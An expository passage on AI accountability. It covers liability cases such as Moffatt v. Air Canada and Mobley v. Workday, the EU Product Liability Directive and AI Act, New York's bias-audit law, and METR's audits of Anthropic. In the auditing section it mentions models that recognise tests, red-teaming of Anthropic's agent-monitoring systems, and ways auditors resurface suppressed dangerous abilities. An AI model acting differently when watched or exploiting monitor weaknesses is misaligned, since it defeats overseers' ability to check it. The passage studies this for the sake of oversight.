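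Technical safeguards deal with only part of the problem. If a hash chain records every edit, an auditor can see that someone changed the figures before an audit and restored them afterwards, but not that two managers settled a difficult case by telephone to avoid writing it down. The retailer would be more likely to get honest records if employees trusted what it would do with them. *Accountability Capture* suggests that organisations limit how far they use these records to monitor workers, and regularly check that the records describe the work properly.

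The invented retailer could let investigators look at a reviewer's records after a complaint but forbid managers from using them to rank staff by speed. It could also log every search of the records, so that someone outside the department could check whether managers obeyed the rule.

These records can also protect employees. If the retailer's overloaded refund reviewer confirms a wrong refusal, that entry alone makes her look careless. The rest of the day's records would show how many refusals she had to confirm and who approved that workload.

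## Who is answerable when one company builds the system and another uses it?

When the invented assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the customer knows the retailer's name but has probably never heard of the model developer. The retailer may blame the model, which it did not train and cannot inspect. The model developer may reply that it has never seen the returns policy. Courts have begun to decide who is answerable for what AI systems tell people and do to them. So far they have given more weight to who offered the system and who could have checked it than to how it works.

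### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked, flew and applied in time, but the airline would not pay. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

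Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

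The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care. Nobody explained how the chatbot came to give the wrong answer, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system the chatbot was. Rivers still found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If the airline had tested the chatbot on questions about bereavement fares and kept the results, it could at least have argued that it had been careful.

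Other missing evidence weakened Air Canada's case. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers assumed that such evidence would not have helped it. He accepted the figure Moffatt had heard from an employee by telephone, about C$380 each way, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. Courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision, but Rivers applied ordinary principles that cover any business that gives its customers information.

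### Google's summary of a publisher

Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. In January 2026, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing group. The overview for the suggested search answered yes, and accused the group of luring customers into subscriptions and changing its name to avoid detection. These claims mixed up the group with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the group to those companies, and the first article cited did not mention the group.

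The group and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. In a judgment dated 28 May and reported in June, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

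Search engines are usually liable for other people's content only if they know that it breaks the law and fail to act, as the law firm SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains. Google claimed this protection. The court refused it and held Google directly liable, because the overview contained new statements worded by the AI, and only Google had influence over that AI. This liability does not depend on fault, according to the official German text of the ruling (LG München I, 2026).

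Google also argued that sensible users know AI answers can be wrong and can check them through the links. The court accepted that users can check, but held that the chance to disprove a false statement does not normally excuse whoever makes it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, because many people read only the headline. The overview made complete sense without the links and did not warn that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to look further. If they had to check every link themselves, the overview would also lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. A prominent warning might have weakened the comparison with headlines, but it would not have answered the objection about usefulness.

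The judges compared the model's text with the pages it cited, which Google could have done as well. Nobody had to explain how the model had produced the text. Because the accusations could seriously damage a business, Google had to prove that they were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The overview had also linked the publishers to a debt collection agency. The judges did not consider that claim damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers lost on that point because they had not disproved it.

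Security Management quotes a Google spokesperson's response that the "overwhelming majority" of AI Overviews are accurate. That may be true, but an overall accuracy rate cannot show that this publisher ran a scam.

The system's unpredictability also counted against Google. According to LG Berlin II (2026), a judgment in another dispute about Google's AI answers, the software writes a new text for every query, so nobody can be sure of getting the same answer twice. Google told the Munich court that the offending texts no longer appeared, but the court granted the order because Google could not reliably rule out their return.

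The Munich decision is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and Google has said it will appeal. Another court has already followed it. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes an order of 24 September 2026 by the regional court in Aachen about AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained twice, but Google declined to act.

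The Aachen judges relied partly on those complaints. They also thought that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That is a poor way to check, because a language model may agree with whatever a user suggests. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is much better. The Munich judges did not decide whether a company has to check a statement before anyone objects to it, because the publishers in their case had objected.

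### A supplier of hiring software

In Google's case, one company built the system and offered it to the public. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the supplier's customers use its software to make decisions about other people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that the discrimination laws he relied on did not apply to it.

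Those laws define an employer to include the employer's agents. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) examines how Mobley used that definition. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his claim continue. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. That finding depended largely on how far the software made those decisions by itself, and a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's own filter would not make its supplier an agent.

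Mobley did not need to know how the model worked to bring his case this far. He received one rejection at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which suggested that no person had read his application.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday objected that the effect of its tools could vary from one employer to another, but the court treated the use of its recommendation system as a single policy (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The group could be very large, because Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the period at issue (Labor and Employment Law Insights). Workday can challenge the grouping again after the two sides have exchanged evidence (Akin, *District Court Grants Preliminary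 Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*).

Workday then tried to end the age claim by arguing that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from "disparate impact", HR Dive reports. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. Two appeal courts in other parts of the country agree with Workday. The California court let the claim continue in March 2026, and Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up that month's order as "not much, carry on". The case was still pending on 23 April 2026, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether the tools discriminated.

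No court has yet required Workday to explain its model, and Mobley may be able to prove disparate impact without an explanation. Suppose a hiring tool advances 300 of 1,000 applicants under 40 but only 150 of 1,000 older ones with similar qualifications. Those figures are strong evidence of a difference, whatever caused it, and an audit might also produce them. The defendant can then try to show that the difference rests on a reasonable factor other than age, but it has to identify that factor, which is difficult if nobody can tell what the model relied on. The lack of an explanation may therefore hurt Workday's defence more than Mobley's claim.

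The agent theory also affects who has to produce evidence. An employer may know only that the software gave an applicant a low score, while the supplier holds the records behind the score. If applicants can also sue the supplier, it must hand over relevant records as a party to the case. The employer remains liable for what its agent does on its behalf.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

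EU law is about to make claims for physical harm easier. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). The 1985 law still applies to earlier products.

The Directive defines software as a product, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider, among other things, any ability it has to keep learning after its release.

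Suppose the invented retailer sells a connected kettle made by another company, whose learned software decides when to switch off the heating element. One night the kettle boils dry and starts a fire that does €9,000 of damage to its owner's kitchen. If the Directive applies, her claim might go like this:

1. She proves the damage and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a fire investigator's report that traces the fire to the kettle.
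2. At her request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, such as temperature logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a million unlabelled sensor readings might not be enough.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the kettle was defective. It also does so if she shows that the kettle broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the fire.
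4. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused the fire if this kind of damage is typical of the defect. A fire is a typical result of a kettle that does not switch off.
5. The manufacturer may disclose everything and still leave her with excessive difficulties, for example because the software is so complex. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely, and the court presumes the rest.
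6. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It might produce a log showing that the kettle switched off two hours before the fire began.

The owner does not have to explain the model at any stage. According to the preamble, she does not even have to explain which features of an AI system make her case hard to prove.

The manufacturer, on the other hand, needs records to reach the last step. Suppose 100 owners each claim €9,000, and only a third of them could prove a defect unaided. The manufacturer would expect to pay about €300,000. If it failed to disclose its logs and had no other evidence to rebut the presumptions, it might have to pay the full €900,000. A company that overlooked crash data on its own servers, as Tesla did, would run the same risk in a European court.

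A manufacturer could weaken its own defence by keeping no logs. It could argue that it had withheld nothing, because it has to disclose only evidence that is "at the defendant's disposal". But the lack of logs would help the owner show that she faced excessive difficulties, and the manufacturer would have little evidence with which to answer her.

A manufacturer cannot escape liability just because nobody understands the model. It has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect. That defence fails if laboratory testing would have revealed the fault, for example by boiling a kettle dry a thousand times. The manufacturer can normally argue that a defect arose only after the sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within its control.

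### Losses and defendants outside the Directive

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It excludes financial loss on its own, damage to property used only for work, and damage to the defective product itself. If a defective kettle damages its owner's home kitchen, for example, she could claim only for the kitchen.

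The main defendant is the manufacturer. The supplier of a defective component, including software, may also be liable, and the injured person can recover the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU, and in some cases against the company that stored and dispatched the product. A shop that merely sold the kettle is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer.

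An organisation that only uses a defective product is not on the list. If a hotel put the kettle in its bedrooms, an injured guest could sue the manufacturer under the Directive but would have to rely on other law to sue the hotel. The hotel's mistakes would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the guest, although the guest's own carelessness might.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Some differences between countries will remain, because a country may remove the defence for defects that nobody could have discovered. A directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, the kettle's owner would have to rely on existing national law. The courts must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

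The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, with similar rules on disclosure and presumptions, but withdrew it in 2025. People with other kinds of loss therefore still depend on each country's ordinary rules of evidence.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The AI Act sets duties that regulators enforce, but it does not itself give an injured person a claim for compensation. For high-risk systems, it assigns most duties before release to the provider and most duties during use to the deployer. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

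| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and documents | Manages risks, tests the system and writes the technical file | Has no duty to repeat the provider's tests |
| Instructions | States the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits | Uses the system as instructed |
| Data | Checks the quality of the training and test data | Makes sure that the input data it controls suit the purpose |
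| Human oversight | Builds in ways to monitor and stop the system | Assigns competent people with enough authority |
| Logs | Keeps those under its control | Keeps those under its control |
| Performance in use | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs | Monitors the system and warns the provider of risks |
| People affected | Designs the system so that deployers can understand its output | Tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them, and explains certain decisions on request |

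Under Article 25, a deployer or any other company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. A company that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank job applicants would be an example of the third.

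The original provider must then cooperate with the new one by supplying information and reasonable technical access. But it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a statement could take on all of a provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. Providers of general-purpose models must separately document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. The invented retailer could learn from this documentation, in general terms, what the model can do, even though the retailer's assistant is not high-risk. But the duty does not cover the records of a particular customer's conversation.

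### When the other company holds the logs

A company that must keep only the logs "under its control" may have to explain a decision without the evidence it needs. Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system that runs on the supplier's computers. The bank has to explain a refusal to the applicant, but the supplier holds the log that shows which data the system used. The bank has not broken its duty to keep logs, because it never controlled this one, but it cannot give the applicant a reliable answer without it.

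The invented retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can log the customer's messages, the order lookup and the assistant's replies, but only the model developer knows whether it changed a safety filter that day or sent some requests to a different version of the model. Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 valid claims in March and wrongly refuses 5% of them instead of the usual 2%. About 300 more customers are refused, and if the average claim is €50, they are owed €15,000 in total.

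The retailer has to pay these customers regardless of why refusals rose. To recover the money from the model developer, it would have to show that a change in the model caused the rise. It could run the same 4,000 past claims through the old and new versions and compare the refusals, but only if the developer still offered the old version. Otherwise, the retailer might be able to show only that refusals rose, which is enough for its customers to be paid but not for it to recover the money from the developer.

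People outside both companies usually have much less evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot, the Munich publishers had copies of the search results, and Mobley had his rejection emails. These were enough to show what each system had produced. A court can order the opposing company to disclose more, but may find it harder to get evidence from a company that is not part of the case, especially one in another country.

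### What the two companies can settle by contract

The retailer can close much of this gap before it launches the assistant. It could require the model developer to keep records of the retailer's requests for as long as the retailer keeps its own, and to stop deleting them as soon as either company expects a dispute. It could also ask for 60 days' notice of any change to the model, including its filters, and for the old version to stay available during that time. The retailer would then have time to replay past claims and run a new silent trial.

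The retailer should also ask for test results in the languages its customers use, including the tests the model failed, and for permission to show them to a court or regulator. A right to see evidence is of little use if the retailer has promised to keep it secret. The contract can also settle who pays for an error, for instance by making the developer cover losses from a change it did not announce.

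A contract between the two companies does not bind the customer. The retailer cannot answer a claim for a faulty kettle by pointing to a clause that makes the developer responsible. The Product Liability Directive forbids companies from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. The companies also generally cannot reassign their duties under the AI Act, except when one puts its name on someone else's system. They can agree on who does the work, but the regulator will still pursue the company that has the legal duty.

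A contract clause also cannot recover a log that nobody kept, or oblige the developer to explain behaviour that it does not understand. A small retailer may have to accept the developer's standard terms. It would then do best to record as much as it can itself and give the assistant less authority, for example by having staff confirm every refusal.

### Which rules reach the refund assistant

Most harm the invented assistant can do is financial, so the Product Liability Directive would seldom apply. The customer may still have a claim under other laws.

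| What goes wrong | Most likely basis for a claim | Does the Directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses a valid €60 refund | Contract and consumer law, against the retailer | No, the loss is only money |
| It promises a refund that the retailer will not pay | Contract or misrepresentation, as in Moffatt's case | No, the loss is only money |
| It shows a customer's address to a stranger | Data protection law, which also covers distress | Not unless the customer suffers injury or other damage that it covers |
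| It falsely tells a courier that a customer is a fraudster | Defamation or, in Germany, personality rights | No, harm to reputation is not covered |
| It advises a customer to keep using a faulty kettle, which burns her | Negligence, against the retailer | Possibly |
| A fraudster tricks it into paying €5,000 | The retailer's contract with the model developer | No, the retailer is a company and lost only money |

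The case of the faulty kettle is uncertain because the Directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Courts have not yet settled whether that exclusion covers an assistant's advice. The retailer could argue that the assistant only gave bad information. The customer could reply that the assistant is software, and that software that gives dangerous advice about a faulty appliance is less safe than she was entitled to expect.

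The Directive's presumptions do not apply to the customer's financial losses, but she may not need them, because her claim depends on the faulty kettle and not on why the assistant refused. The retailer has a harder claim against the model developer. If their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, and the retailer pays €8,000 a year, it can recover at most €8,000 of the €15,000 it had to pay in March, even if it can prove that the developer's update caused the errors.

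## Who should check the organisation's own evidence?

An employer that buys hiring software may have only the supplier's word that the software treats applicants fairly. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require the employer or the supplier to explain how the tool works.

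### How to calculate an impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group that the tool selects most often.

Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so that good results for white women do not hide poor ones for Black women.

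Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the law. A rejected applicant might still use the figure in a discrimination claim under another law.

A ratio of 0.6 does not prove that the tool treats women worse than men. Suppose it selects half of the applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of those for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 750 of the 1,000 men and 350 of the 1,000 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the rest apply for office jobs, the tool selects 375 + 25 = 400 men and 175 + 65 = 240 women. The overall ratio is 0.6, but the ratio for each kind of job is 1. With different numbers, an auditor who combined the jobs could miss a real bias.

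A ratio of 1 does not prove that the tool is any good either, since a lottery would also produce a ratio of about 1 while rejecting many of the best applicants. The calculation ignores qualifications, so it cannot show whether the tool was wrong to reject a particular person. It is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If a tool selects 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women, the ratio is again 0.6, but selecting four more women would have raised it to 1. The audit does not have to cover age or disability, so a good result would do little to help an employer facing an age claim like Derek Mobley's.

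### Employers that decide they are exempt

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months for the documents it requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering only employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions that people reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters read a score alongside a CV can decide that the law does not apply. It does not have to tell anyone or give its reasons, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell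 whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

This discretion gives employers a reason to avoid audits. An employer that commissions one may have to publish figures that rejected applicants can use against it, and it can avoid publishing anything by considering itself exempt. If the city disagrees, it can fine the employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people working on such audits. They likewise concluded that unclear definitions had left employers, suppliers and auditors to decide what the law meant in practice.

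The students' figures are now old, but a later audit found that enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so few have reason to complain. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of the calls did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

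The department agreed to act on most of the comptroller's recommendations, so employers can no longer count on the city waiting for complaints. But better enforcement has less effect on employers that can plausibly claim their recruiters make the decisions. To test that claim, the city would need records of how recruiters use the scores. If recruiters interviewed 98 of the 100 highest-scoring applicants and almost nobody else, it would be hard to believe that the score was only one factor among many. The city could also require every employer that uses a scoring tool to publish a short statement, including its reasons if it considers itself exempt.

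### What an auditor can learn from different kinds of access

A bias auditor in New York needs little more than counts of applicants, but checking other claims requires more. If the invented retailer hired an auditor to examine its refund assistant, her access would limit what she could establish.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sending messages to the assistant | That it can make certain mistakes, and how often it makes them in her conversations | How often it makes them with real customers |
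| Records of real conversations and refunds | Error rates for customers, including those who write in a second language | Faults that no customer has triggered yet |
| The retailer's internal tests and documents | Which failures the retailer knew about, and whether it reported every test | Problems that nobody tested for or wrote down |
| The model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces | Weaknesses that ordinary messages seldom reveal | How the retailer uses the model |
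| Interviews with staff | Why they released the assistant, and what doubts they had | Anything they do not know or will not tell her |

If the auditor can only exchange messages with the assistant, she also has to trust that she is testing the version customers use, and some models can recognise a test. Records help with both problems. The retailer's assurance case reported that the assistant wrongly refused 80 of 4,000 valid claims, or 2%, compared with 3% for staff. But the retailer's own reviewers had decided which claims were valid. Suppose the assistant also refused 500 claims that they had judged invalid. The auditor re-examines 100 of these at random, which takes ten hours at six minutes a claim, and finds that 8 were valid. That suggests about 40 valid claims among the 500, which would bring the wrong refusals to 120 out of roughly 4,040 valid claims, or 3%. The assistant would then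 have no advantage over staff, unless the reviewers' mistakes had also made the staff's figure too low.

With access to internal tests, she could find out how many times the retailer had tried before it got a good result. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more access than this. An auditor with a model's weights can calculate how a small change to a message would affect the output, and use that to search for harmful inputs much more efficiently than by trial and error. She can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back easily. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have documents, training data and internal test results as well. They suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, without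 being given a copy of the model.

The argument is convincing for claims about what a determined attacker could make a model do. It matters less for a claim about ordinary refunds, where records of real cases are usually more informative than weights. The retailer also could not give its auditor the weights, because the model developer holds them.

By 2026 some leading AI developers had given outsiders considerable access to their staff and internal systems. METR, a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has done much of this work. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where its employee worked with someone from another research organisation. Nobody could have found those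 weaknesses by sending questions to a public chatbot. But these tests were voluntary, and another developer could refuse them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its most ambitious check, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps to build the next, a developer's models may improve faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

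*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The scores included those of unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's measurements of them.

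Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

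The interviews helped METR judge what was causing the acceleration. One researcher said they tried many more ideas because AI had made each one quicker to test. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain. In informal polls, staff also said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the result. An auditor who relied only on interviews could have badly overestimated the acceleration.

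Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted confidential information, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds and because the redacted material might show other laboratories how to accelerate.

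### What METR found in the company's own reports

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

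The public statement was consistent with 1.97, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower number. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because two was the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Only someone who had seen both versions of the report could have made this criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but says the company may already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

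Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

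In an earlier review in May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". This judgement about the evidence was the most useful part of the review, because the same method could produce a wrong conclusion about the next model even though the conclusion was right this time. An auditor who reported only whether she agreed with the company would have left it out.

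### Who pays, who chooses and who can block publication

A checker who finds a problem must be able to report it without losing her income or her next assignment. Her independence therefore depends on who pays her, who chooses her and who can stop her from publishing. The checks described so far differ on all three.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
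| Bias audit in New York City | Usually the employer or the software supplier | Usually whoever pays | The employer, which must publish a summary if the law covers its tool |
| METR's October 2026 review of a risk report | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR's November 2026 assessment | METR's donors, with free use of AI from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
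| Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement | New York State | The comptroller | The comptroller |

Local Law 144 bars auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or supplier beyond the audit itself. That rules out obvious conflicts, but an employer can still hire whichever qualified auditor seems least demanding, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

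METR avoids the problem of fees by accepting no payment for its evaluations. Its donors can evidently support a large organisation, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. However, METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers measure the use of their models), which it also uses for its own research. An organisation that needs a company's cooperation can lose something even if the company never pays it. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot project with several companies, that the need for good working relationships affected the project's design, including the offer of a "silent exit option" to participating companies.

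Control over publication changed in autumn 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a review that METR published on 20 October, and to redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers of a review published on these terms cannot know whether the company has vetoed others.

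Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier, and METR expected them to govern its later work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR access similar to an employee's and said that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). METR may disclose that Anthropic has made redactions and whether its findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

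Without this last right, a reader of the November assessment might have assumed that the published evidence was all METR had. The right is still an incomplete safeguard, because somebody has to decide which redactions matter enough to mention. In its earlier pilot project, METR removed some supporting details without telling readers, because it judged that they did not affect its conclusions.

Some critics think these arrangements cannot work. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would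 probably have to withdraw from all work on Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has.

Gyges wrote before the new terms and before METR published its criticisms in November. METR suggested that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But one critical report cannot show what would happen if METR found something that threatened the company's survival. The comparison with banks fails for the reason Gyges gives, which is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. Under Bovens's definition, METR can question Anthropic and judge its answers, but any consequences have to come from others, such as regulators, investors or customers.

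### Secrets, security and cost

Companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some evidence from the public. Anthropic points out that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about training or computing power is commercially sensitive. One option is to let an auditor see the withheld evidence and judge whether it needs to stay secret. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 for another Anthropic risk report, which contained five redactions. METR thought that disclosing any of them would have disadvantaged Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding. It accepted Anthropic's stated reasons for four of them, although one passage withheld as intellectual property contained only commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had redacted the fifth for public safety, and METR suggested adding operational security as a reason.

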